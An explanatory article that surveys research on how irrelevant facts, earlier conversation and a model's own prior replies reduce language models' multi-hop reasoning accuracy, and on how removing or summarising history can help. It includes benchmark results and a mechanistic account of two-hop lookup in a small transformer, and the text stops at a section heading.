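# Irrelevant prior context in multi-hop reasoning by language models, and why removing history can raise accuracy

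## Hops, prior context and what it means to remove history

In multi-hop reasoning, the result of one inference is the starting point for the next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve many multi-hop problems when each is presented alone. They often fail on the same problems when their input also contains irrelevant facts, an unrelated conversation, or text they wrote earlier. In several controlled experiments, accuracy rose when researchers removed that material or replaced it with a short statement of the established results. This may seem odd, because deleting text adds no information. Explaining it requires knowing how a model reads its input and exactly what each experiment removed.

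### What the model reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Liu (2026) counted five tokens for a four-digit number in the Qwen models and three in Llama, in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the sequence so far. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so whatever the model writes becomes part of its input.

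The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of 1 million tokens for the company's recent models and warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. "Prior context" means everything in the window before the model answers or takes its next step.

Current language models are mostly transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The token that the model is processing has a query vector $q$. Every token up to that point, numbered $j$, has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The match between query and key gives a score $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries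 in a key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, a weighted average of the values. To prevent the model from using later tokens, a mask sets their scores to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. The original transformer ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer.

The attention weights are all positive and sum to one, so every token in the context takes some share. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of the token's score, so one token that matches closely can take more weight than many that don't. If the token the model needs has a score of 5, a hundred unrelated tokens with a score of 0 leave it about 60% of the weight. If the only other token also scores 5, the needed token gets 50%. The formula also has no term for who wrote a token. Chat systems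 mark which text came from the user and which from the model, but those markers are tokens too.

### A family puzzle

Ana is the mother of Ben. Dora is the mother of Eli. Ben is the father of Cara. Eli is the father of Finn. Who is Ana's grandchild?

Reaching the answer, Cara, takes two hops, from Ana to Ben and from Ben to Cara. Ben is the bridge entity, where the first hop ends and the second begins. The question does not mention Ben, so the model has to find his name before it can look for the right child. The sentences about Dora, Eli and Finn form a distractor chain. They are true and have the same form as the useful sentences, but they are irrelevant to this answer. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used puzzles of this shape for their experiments in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* In their terms, Ana is the source entity and Cara is the end entity of the target chain.

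Whether a sentence is a distractor depends on the question. If the question were about Dora's grandchild, the two chains would swap roles. The puzzle is also harder to solve by shortcut than it looks. The rule "pick someone who has a parent but no child" leaves both Cara and Finn, so a model using it would have to guess between them.

The context of the family puzzle contains all the facts, so a failure can't be due to a gap in the model's knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) belongs to another line of research, on problems in which the model must recall the bridge entity from its training. A failure on those problems may just be a gap in knowledge.

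### Written steps and reread transcripts

A model can try to name Cara at once, or it can first write that Ana's child is Ben and that Ben's child is Cara. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called these intermediate steps a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, and the largest models imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled.

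In two of their control experiments, the model did about as well as it did with no steps: when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the gain came from meaningful steps that were already in the context when the model answered. Reasoning history is therefore useful, at least while the model still needs it, and any argument for deleting it has to account for this.

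Reasoning models do this without worked examples. Their developers train them to write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the trace as a place to break down the prompt and consider several approaches. The programmer Armin Ronacher said in August 2026 that these traces "really are just text". Users often cannot see them, but they take up room in the context window like any other text.

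A chat model has no memory of a conversation apart from the transcript. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, the developer's program resends the earlier messages and replies along with the new message. OpenAI can also store the transcript on its own servers, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input at every turn. A reply from turn 2, including any mistakes in it, is therefore still part of the input at turn 20.

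Providers handle reasoning traces less uniformly. Anthropic keeps traces from earlier turns by default in its recent models and removes them in its older models. OpenAI has described a default that carries over inputs and outputs but not reasoning tokens, and some of its models now have a setting that carries over the reasoning too. Two chatbots with identical visible transcripts may therefore have different prior context.

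### Four kinds of prior context

Irrelevant facts can be part of the problem itself, as the Dora chain is. The model has to use the question alone to work out which sentences matter.

Unrelated text or conversation can come before an intact problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added one of three things to questions from eleven existing test sets. These were a random document, a random conversation from real chatbot logs, or a hard negative, which is a distractor written to resemble the material the question needs. They filtered out cases where the addition might have helped. For the family puzzle, a random document could be an article about steel bridges, and a hard negative could be a paragraph about another family that includes someone named Ana.

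The third kind is the model's own earlier replies, which can cause problems when a user reveals a problem bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) split complete problems into pieces, called shards, and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. One task starts with the question of how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user reveals only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers in the first turn has to invent the missing numbers, and the invented numbers stay in the transcript.

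The last kind of prior context is the model's own earlier steps on the same problem. When the model looks for Ben's child, its history includes the search that led to Ben, along with any detour through Dora. Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* that in ordinary chain-of-thought, each new step depends on the original question and all the steps so far.

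Being irrelevant and being wrong are different faults, though they are easy to confuse. For example, "Eli is the father of Finn" is correct but irrelevant, while an earlier reply that names Finn as Ana's grandchild is relevant but wrong. A thousand blank spaces have neither fault, but they make the context longer.

### Four ways of removing history

Suppose a user sends the first two facts of the puzzle and asks who Ana's grandchild is. The model answers "Eli" before it has all the facts. The user then sends the other two. The model's input for its second attempt depends on how the system handles the history.

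| Treatment | What remains in the context |
|---|---|
| Full history | All four facts, the question, and the wrong guess "Eli" |
| Deletion | "Ben is the father of Cara. Eli is the father of Finn." The question has gone, and so has the link from Ana to Ben |
| User's turns only | All four facts and the question, without the guess |
| Summary | The new facts and a short account of the first exchange, which may or may not repeat "Eli" |
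| Restatement | "Ben is the father of Cara. Eli is the father of Finn. Who is Ben's child?" |

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these ways of removing history with keeping the full transcript. For deletion, the model received only the current message, or, in a milder variant, the current message and the most recent exchange. To keep only the user's turns, the researchers replaced each model reply with a placeholder, so that the transcript still alternated between user and model.

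"Summary" can mean different things. Huang and colleagues kept the user's messages and had the model under test condense each of its replies to one sentence, so a wrong guess could survive in shorter form. Anthropic's compaction service summarises the older parts of a conversation as it nears the limit of the context window. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) replaced the whole history with a state, an exact record of where the task stood, which was always right because a separate program computed it.

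Restating the remaining problem is used more for reasoning steps than for conversation. In the method of Teng and colleagues, the model splits the current question into sub-questions. It answers those it can answer independently, treats the results as given facts, and combines the rest into a new question with the same answer as the old one. The restated puzzle no longer mentions Ana, and nothing is lost as long as the first hop was right. Like any state, the new question has to contain everything needed to solve the rest of the problem.

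### Why a gain after removal is ambiguous

Şenol gave GPT-4o-mini 48 sharded arithmetic problems, once with its own earlier replies in the context and once with only the user's messages. It solved 33 with the replies and 43 without. The replies may have misled the model, but removing them also shortened the context, brought the user's facts closer together, reduced the share of irrelevant text, and removed any wrong intermediate answers. Şenol therefore does not attribute the difference to the content of the replies alone. Each of these changes needs to be tested separately.

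To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to add text with no content of interest and leave the rest unchanged. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted essays, then blank space, between the evidence and the question. In the strictest version, they masked the inserted tokens so that the model could not attend to them, but the tokens still counted toward position. Liu disputes that this isolates length. In a retrieval task with a small Qwen model, masking about 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu's explanation is that masking creates a long gap in positions, which never occurs in training. Visible neutral text looks like the better control, but experimenters also need to check that it is neutral. On multiple-choice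 exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space reduced the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while other filler hardly reduced it.

Deleting the text between a fact and the question moves the fact closer to the question, and that alone might help. Isolating the effect of position requires keeping the same text and changing its order. Du and colleagues tested the effect of distance by placing all the evidence immediately before the question in a long input. Accuracy still dropped by a similar amount, so distance cannot be the whole explanation in their tests.

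A test of relevance must vary the content of the surrounding text while keeping length and position fixed. Liu did this with a sentence that gives a secret code for a river, surrounded either by neutral filler or by sentences of the same form about other codes, some of which gave the river a conflicting code. In the family puzzle, the equivalent test would replace the two sentences of the Dora chain with two sentences about the weather that have the same number of tokens. If accuracy rises, length is not the reason. Liu's conflicting codes show that a test of relevance can easily measure the effect of contradiction too. The Dora chain avoids this problem because it contradicts nothing.

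The effect of errors is the hardest to isolate, because a model that has made many mistakes usually has a long history as well. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two by writing the history themselves. In their task, each turn names an entry in a dictionary, and the model adds its value to a running total. The researchers filled the earlier turns with answers in the model's usual format and set the error rate, which could be zero. The difference in accuracy at turn 100 between a history full of errors and a corrected one shows the effect of the errors, while any drop from turn 1 to turn 100 with a perfect history is due to something about the long context.

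In conversations, sharding a problem also changes its wording, so Laban and Hayashi gave the model all the shards at once, as a list in a single message. If a model succeeds with the list but fails when the shards arrive one by one, the rewording is not the cause. Huang and colleagues tested whether an earlier reply does harm because of what it says or only because it adds text. They selected turns in which GPT-5.2 had carried over a mistaken intent, faulty code or a false fact from its earlier replies. When they replaced those replies with random encyclopedia passages or code of equal length, all 96 cases of carry-over disappeared. This is decent evidence against length as the cause, but it is weaker than it seems, because the replacement text contained no earlier answer for the model to carry over.

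Şenol's computed summary shortens the context and removes the replies, but it also gives the model the correct intermediate result, so, as Şenol says, it "tests a mitigation, not a mechanism". If the summary in the family puzzle includes the fact that Ana's child is Ben, the model no longer has to work out the first hop. One would expect it to do better on the remaining one-hop problem whatever else the context contained.

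## Irrelevant facts inside a multi-step puzzle

Researchers measure the harm from irrelevant facts by taking problems a model can solve, adding facts that don't change the answer, and counting the errors. The Dora chain in the family puzzle is one such addition. An early experiment added one sentence to each problem. Later experiments vary how many facts they add, how similar those facts are to the useful ones, and how many hops the problem takes.

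### One extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 GSM8K problems, each needing two to seven steps, that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They inserted one irrelevant sentence immediately before the question in each problem. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

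With chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family, solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of the altered ones. The real loss may be slightly smaller, because selecting problems that some method had already solved inflates the 95%. The model solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This is a very strict measure because each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all of them for only about 13 problems.

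Accuracy depended on the content of the irrelevant sentence. It was 63% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. It was 68% when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character, such as "Jeanne's father", and 77% when it used an unrelated name. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference, with accuracy at 70% for numbers close to those in the problem and 75% for numbers far from them.

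Some errors came from using the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria's soap costs $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. An added sentence stated that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With least-to-most prompting, which has the model break the problem into subproblems first, the model replaced the two months with ten and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it didn't use the ten in any calculation but still wrongly answered $96.

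Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72% to 88%. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably. Adding a sentence that told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 78%. Even the best combination of methods passed only 45 problems on the strict count.

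### Distractors attached to a graph

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a set of problems built to measure how the harm grows as distractors accumulate, which a test with a single distracting sentence can't show. A program generates each problem from a dependency graph, in which the nodes are quantities and an arrow runs from each quantity to any that depend on it. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can always find an order in which to compute the quantities. It then picks a solution path with a chosen number of steps.

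The program then adds distractors, quantities that the solution doesn't use. A distractor can have a fixed value or depend on quantities from the solution path or on other distractors. The arrows only run forward, so nothing on the solution path depends on a distractor and the answer can't change. Finally, the program uses templates to turn the arrows into sentences and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant ones together.

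In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. The Science Park has 4 Zion Markets, and 4 × 4 is 16, but all arithmetic is modulo 5, so the answer is 1, the remainder when 16 is divided by 5. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities on the solution path, so it looks like a natural next step.

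Yang and colleagues score each solution in three ways:

- Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- Path accuracy requires every needed dependency and no unneeded quantity, but it ignores mistakes in calculation.
- Answer accuracy looks only at the final number.

Any solution that passes on step accuracy also passes on path accuracy. A solution that takes a needless detour fails on path accuracy, and therefore on step accuracy too, even if it ends with the right number. Answer accuracy has the opposite weakness of being too lenient, because a random guess among the five possible answers is right one time in five.

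The researchers tested six models on problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems per condition. The prompt included five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, so some solutions that failed on step accuracy still reached the right number. The distractors also made the problems longer, and the researchers didn't test a version with the same amount of neutral text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the distractors' content from the effect of length.

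### Does each distractor do more harm in a deeper problem?

Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly $E \propto m^{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of distractors and a larger $\delta$ means that errors climb faster as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, they report a $\delta$ of about 0.11 at two reasoning steps and 0.49 at five, so errors climbed faster in the longer puzzles.

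The second exponent does not fit the accuracy figures. At five steps, the step error rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, a factor of 1.4. An exponent of 0.49 would have raised it by a factor of 3.8, to over 200%. The two endpoints imply an exponent of about 0.13, barely above the one reported for two steps. The 0.49 may refer to some other measure, but as reported it is poor evidence that depth multiplies the harm.

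Another, simpler reason to expect larger losses in deeper problems is that they have more steps at which a model can go wrong. Suppose that every step succeeds independently with the same probability. Grok-3-Beta's results at five steps would then correspond to a success rate per step of 84% with one distractor and 72% with fifteen. At those rates, accuracy on a two-step problem would be 71% and 51%. The added distractors would remove 28% of the correct solutions at two steps and 56% at five, even though they affected each step equally at both depths. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows that accuracy can fall more steeply in deeper problems without distractors having a stronger effect on each step.

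### What training and search can do

Models can learn to ignore distractors, at least in problems with no more steps than those they trained on. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The table shows its step accuracy after three kinds of training.

| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors |
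|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| Few distractors | 67% | 65% | 7% |
| Many distractors | 82% | 78% | 19% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that contained distractors and did not lower accuracy on problems without them. It helped much less on problems deeper than those in training. On these deeper problems, training with few distractors worked worse than training with none, which is a bit surprising.

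Most errors by the model trained without distractors came from choosing the wrong path. On problems with distractors and up to 15 steps, its path accuracy was 41% and its step accuracy 36%, so only about 5% of its solutions followed the right path but made an arithmetic error.

Search helped a little more. The researchers trained a second model to score unfinished solutions, using examples in which every step from the first mistake onwards was labelled wrong. At each step, their system generated several continuations and kept those with the highest scores. For the model trained with many distractors, this raised accuracy from 19% to 24% on the deeper problems, but only from 78% to 79% on problems of familiar depth. The irrelevant sentences stay in the problem throughout, but the search can discard partial solutions that have started to use them.

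### Difficulty, length and the share of relevant statements

In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate three sources of difficulty. Their puzzles start with several people who have attributes such as sock colour and the music they last heard. A list of statements then changes these attributes in order. For example, one statement might be that everyone wearing green socks now listens to electronic music. Each puzzle ends with a question about one attribute of one person.

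Relevant statements change that person's attributes, while distractors change only other people's. Because both have the same form and attributes keep changing, a solver has to check each statement against the person's current attributes before dismissing it.

The researchers varied the difficulty from 1 to 10, the number of statements from 20 to 250, and the share of relevant statements from 5% to 95%. Difficulty sets the number of people and attributes. They tested 22 reasoning models. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models as one setting rises, averaged over the other two settings.

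| Model | 20 → 250 statements | Difficulty 1 → 10 | Low → high share of relevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 76% | 100% → 82% | 97% → 91% |
| o3 | 99% → 68% | 96% → 80% | 93% → 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% → 27% | 82% → 36% | 61% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% → 29% | 68% → 16% | 38% → 53% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 57% → 24% | 62% → 17% | 47% → 32% |

Kaiser and colleagues call length the dominant factor. That holds for the first three models in the table, but Flash-Lite and EXAONE lost more to difficulty. (The comparison depends on the ranges tested, of course. A puzzle with 1,000 statements or 30 people might reverse it.)

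Part of the length effect also comes from a cap of about 32,000 tokens on the prompt and response together. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 21% on puzzles with 250 statements, but it hit the cap in 268 of 350 attempts. It solved 72 of the other 82, which were probably on easier puzzles. Even so, hitting the cap is a very different failure from failing to follow the puzzle.

Most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better at either extreme. At a fixed length, fewer distractors means more steps, so changing the share of relevant statements changes both. With 100 statements, a 5% share gives five changes to follow among 95 distractors, and a 95% share gives 95 changes among five. As the share rose, accuracy would fall steadily if only the number of needed steps mattered, and rise steadily if only distractors mattered. The dip in the middle suggests that both reduce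 accuracy. At 250 statements, most of the curves are flat or rise only gently, perhaps because many models were failing anyway.

### False trails in two-hop questions

In multi-hop question answering, distractors can supply a complete chain of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Each HotpotQA question requires combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard distractor version, the model receives those two paragraphs and eight others. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, replaced two or four of those eight with invented ones. The number of paragraphs stayed the same, and the invented ones were slightly shorter on average than the originals, so extra length can't explain the results.

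One question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. A fake paragraph describes the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and another fake paragraph gives that arena's capacity as 4,500. The Maple Leaf Arena is a false bridge entity, and only the word "home" rules it out. Lee and colleagues apply a similar idea in their hard negatives, to text placed before a problem.

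The study scored answers by F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87 to 80 with two fakes and, on another set of questions, from 91 to 77 with four. Llama-2-70B lost 12 and 21 points in the same two tests.

To test whether it mattered that the fake paragraphs formed a chain, Bhuiya and colleagues compared linked fakes with the same number of fakes taken from different chains. The linked fakes lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 15 points and the unlinked ones by 7. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-70B (16 against 13) and Mixtral (21 against 17), and GPT-3.5 did very slightly worse with the unlinked fakes. Linked fakes were therefore usually more harmful, which fits the idea, discussed later, that a model may end up guessing between parallel chains.

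Shared wording alone seems fairly harmless. The researchers also tried an older method, which adds paragraphs that share many of the question's words but offer no connected line of reasoning. This method had worked well against earlier, specially trained systems, but it did not lower the scores of the three open models they tested.

The remedies from the arithmetic experiments helped little here. Voting among several answers reduced Llama-2-13B's loss from 19 points to 16. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information made little difference to that model and increased Llama-2-70B's loss from about 15 points to 20. The instruction may not have helped because the models treated the false trail as relevant.

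To check that the questions were still fair, the researchers reviewed samples by hand and discarded 13 that contained contradictions. They also gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the key sentences from the real and fake paragraphs and averaged 71%. They concluded that the fake paragraphs do not affect people, but this is hard to judge because nobody answered the same questions without them.

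### Distractors between the hops

The order of the facts can also matter. In the family puzzle, the sentence about Dora and Eli comes between the two sentences that link Ana to Cara. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) studied this arrangement in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* They gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, one document containing the bridge entity and another containing the answer, often in different languages, and inserted a growing number of distractor documents between them.

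The distractors lowered F1. Documents on the same topic as the first-hop document lowered it more than random documents did. The number of inserted documents was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Putting the second-hop document before the first-hop one lowered F1 further, although the model had the same facts.

However, Meng and colleagues ran this test only on multilingual questions that the model had answered correctly despite failing to name the bridge entity when asked directly. The model may have reached those answers in a way that is easily disrupted. Its accuracy might drop less on questions for which it can identify the bridge entity.

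### Depth or resemblance?

*CRiT-QA* (2026) pairs two-hop questions with two distractor chains and four-hop questions with four, each chain starting from a different hop. From two hops to four, F1 fell from 53 to 37 for GPT-4o and from 53 to 36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the number of hops and the number of distractors rise together, the fall can't be attributed to either one alone, so it isn't strong evidence that distractors do more harm as hops increase.

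A fall of this size can happen without any distractors. When Meng and colleagues also gave Gemma-3-27B English questions with only the documents it needed, its F1 fell from 56 at two hops to 41 at four. The models and questions differ, so one result can't be subtracted from the other, but depth alone could plausibly account for most of the decline in *CRiT-QA*.

The older arithmetic results are mixed. Shi and colleagues tested problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy dropped on problems of four or more steps, but with least-to-most prompting it stayed fairly level.

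A cleaner test would vary depth and the number of distractors independently and compare the losses in accuracy. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created logic problems with 5 to 20 levels of depth and up to 20 distractor rules. Some distractors are copies of needed rules with one property replaced by a new one, so they overlap heavily with the useful text. Accuracy fell as depth increased and as distractors were added, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were more robust than the other models. This is evidence for two separate effects, but it does not establish that one magnifies the other.

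There is better evidence that resemblance matters. In arithmetic, on-topic sentences hurt performance more than off-topic ones. In HotpotQA, linked fakes usually hurt it more than unlinked ones, and in Meng and colleagues' test, documents related to the first hop hurt it more than random ones. Each comparison keeps the number of distractors fixed.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, mixed a four-step chain of if-then rules with up to 128 rules that had the same grammar but concerned unrelated entities. Of the 16 open-weight models they tested, only some lost accuracy, mainly at high distractor counts. This is weak evidence that such distractors do less harm than those in GSM-DC, where 15 caused losses, because the correct answer to every problem was "True". A model that had stopped following the chain and always answered "True" would have scored 100%. When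 Islam and colleagues added a contradiction that made "Indeterminate" the correct answer, the instruction-tuned models scored almost zero. A habit of answering "True" could explain both the limited losses and the near-zero scores.

I think the evidence suggests that an irrelevant fact does more harm when it resembles the relevant ones, and that more reasoning steps give it more chances to cause an error.

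 None of these experiments settles whether close resemblance costs even more in a deep problem than in a shallow one.

Another limitation is the age of the models tested. The newest are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on which *GraphNIAH* (2026) compared five types of distractor in long inputs. None of the experiments includes the flagship models released in autumn 2026, and the results for Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1 are a poor guide to those models. GPT-5, released in 2025, already averaged about 90% or more in *CogniLoad* whether relevant statements were rare or common, and most of its errors were on puzzles with 250 statements.

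## How a transformer follows two hops, and why distractors make it guess

Error counts show that a distractor chain does harm, but not what happens inside the model. To find out, Guo and colleagues used puzzles like the one about Ana and Dora to train a transformer small enough that they could study its inner workings. They then compared its behaviour with that of full-sized language models.

### An even split between chains

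The full-sized models were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as chat assistants. Guo and colleagues wrote six templates about family relations, places, languages, species and time zones. In one, A is the mother of B and B is the mother of C, and the text ends at "Therefore, A is the grandmother of". They filled the templates with common first names and invented place and species names so that real-world knowledge would help little. They measured the probability that the model gave to the correct next word, so the model could not write out steps.

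Llama 2 7B answered correctly when the prompt contained only one chain. When the prompt also contained a second chain, the probability of the right answer fell by half in every template, and the end of the other chain became about equally likely. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B behaved similarly with one distractor chain. With several distractor chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better than Llama 2, and OLMo did worse.

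With the extra text added, the probability was split evenly between the two end entities, which together received about as much as the single one had before. This shows that the model had narrowed the answer down to the ends of the chains but had not identified which end belonged to Ana. The drop alone would not show this, because the lost probability could have gone to any word in the prompt.

### The small model

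Guo and colleagues' synthetic task reduces the puzzle to a list of names. The family puzzle would become "Ana Ben Dora Eli Ben Cara Eli Finn Ana", where each pair is a parent followed by a child, the final Ana is the query, and the correct next symbol is Cara. The real sequences had five chains and used a vocabulary of 30 symbols. The two hops of a chain always came in order, but chains could interleave. Symbols changed roles in every sequence, so there were no fixed relations to memorise.

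The transformer had three layers with one attention head each. The layers also had feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Skipping all of these parts barely changed the model's accuracy, so it relied almost entirely on attention.

By about step 400 of training, the model had learned to pick one of the five end symbols at random. That would make it right about 20% of the time, compared with 3% if it guessed among all 30 symbols. After about step 800, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Guo and colleagues inspected the attention weights before and after the jump and found that the model used two different methods.

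### Guessing by elimination

At step 400, each child token in the second layer attends equally to all the parent tokens before it and stores a blend of them. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the child tokens. The information it collects from each child token raises the score of that child's name and lowers the scores of the parents stored with it.

| Child token | Name it raises | Names it lowers |
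|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ben | Ana |
| Eli | Eli | Ana, Dora |
| Cara | Cara | Ana, Dora, Ben |
| Finn | Finn | Ana, Dora, Ben, Eli |

If every entry counted as one point, Cara and Finn would each have +1, Eli 0, Ben −1, Dora −3 and Ana −4. The real contributions vary in size, but a bridge entity still gains as a child and loses as a parent, while an end entity only gains. The method amounts to the parent-but-no-child shortcut. It ignores the query, so a question about Dora would produce the same tie.

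To measure these contributions, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the model into scores for the next token. At step 400, an end symbol's value vector added about 7.1 to its own score and subtracted about 1.6 from the scores of earlier bridge symbols. It had almost no effect on the scores of later bridge symbols, so the subtraction depended on what the model had read in that sequence, not on anything memorised.

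The paper is inconsistent about the first layer. According to the main text, each child token already copies its parent in that layer during the guessing stage, but in the attention maps for step 400, each token attends to everything before it. The elimination works either way, because it only requires telling parents from children, and a symbol's position is enough for that in this task.

With a single chain, Cara is the only candidate left after elimination. A model could therefore solve every single-chain problem without linking Ana to Cara, so its success wouldn't show that it can follow two hops. This is also one way removing irrelevant facts can raise accuracy. Without the sentences about Dora's family, only one candidate remains and the model guesses correctly, though its reasoning hasn't improved.

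### Following the chain

The method that appears after the jump does use the query. Guo and colleagues call it the sequential query mechanism, and it needs one layer of preparation and one layer for each hop:

1. In the first layer, each child token copies its parent. Ben's token now carries "Ana", Eli's carries "Dora", Cara's carries "Ben" and Finn's carries "Eli".
2. In the second layer, the query "Ana" matches the token that carries "Ana". That token is Ben, and the query position copies "Ben".
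3. In the third layer, the query position uses "Ben" to find the token that carries "Ben". That token is Cara, and the model outputs it.

A token has to store a second name without losing its own. Guo and colleagues found that the copied information overlapped less with the original symbol vectors than two random vectors would with each other, which suggests that the model keeps it in a separate part of the token's vector. Each lookup resembles what an induction head does, a common circuit that finds an earlier match and copies what came after it.

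Dora's chain has little effect because none of its tokens carries "Ana" or "Ben". Adding more such chains should also make little difference, because one close match can outweigh many tokens that don't match.

However, the chains in this task never share a symbol, so each lookup has exactly one match. If the family puzzle also mentioned a different Ana, the mother of Gus, both Ben's token and Gus's token would carry "Ana", and the first lookup would be split between them. A model that follows chains perfectly in the synthetic task could therefore fail on this puzzle. This fits the finding that distractors do more harm when they resemble the useful facts, and hard negatives are often built this way.

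### How many layers a hop needs

Following a chain of $k$ hops in this way takes $k+1$ layers. For a single hop, two layers are close to the minimum, since Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger to do the same lookup.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, describes a faster method for longer chains. After the first layer, Cara's token carries "Ben". In the second layer, it uses "Ben" to find the earlier Ben token, which carries "Ana", and copies "Ana" from it. Cara's token now carries her grandmother's name, which the query can retrieve directly in the third layer. Each further layer doubles how far up its chain a token can reach, so the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm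 of $k$.

| Hops | Layers, one hop at a time | Layers, by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues' model learned to follow one hop at a time, and they conclude that transformers tend to use that method. But both methods need three layers for two hops, so doubling would not have reduced the number of layers. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn to do with eight hops.

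The outcome may also depend on the setup. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a three-layer transformer trained on single lookups could learn any of three circuits, depending on its initial weights. Guo and colleagues, however, got consistent results from different random seeds.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) that the hops also tend to happen in order when models recall facts from training instead of reading them in the prompt, with the bridge entity forming in lower layers. A model can also get more depth by running the same layers again, as GPT-6 Astra does with its looped design. Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports a small test of recalled facts in which Astra managed roughly four or five hops without written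 steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why the change is sudden

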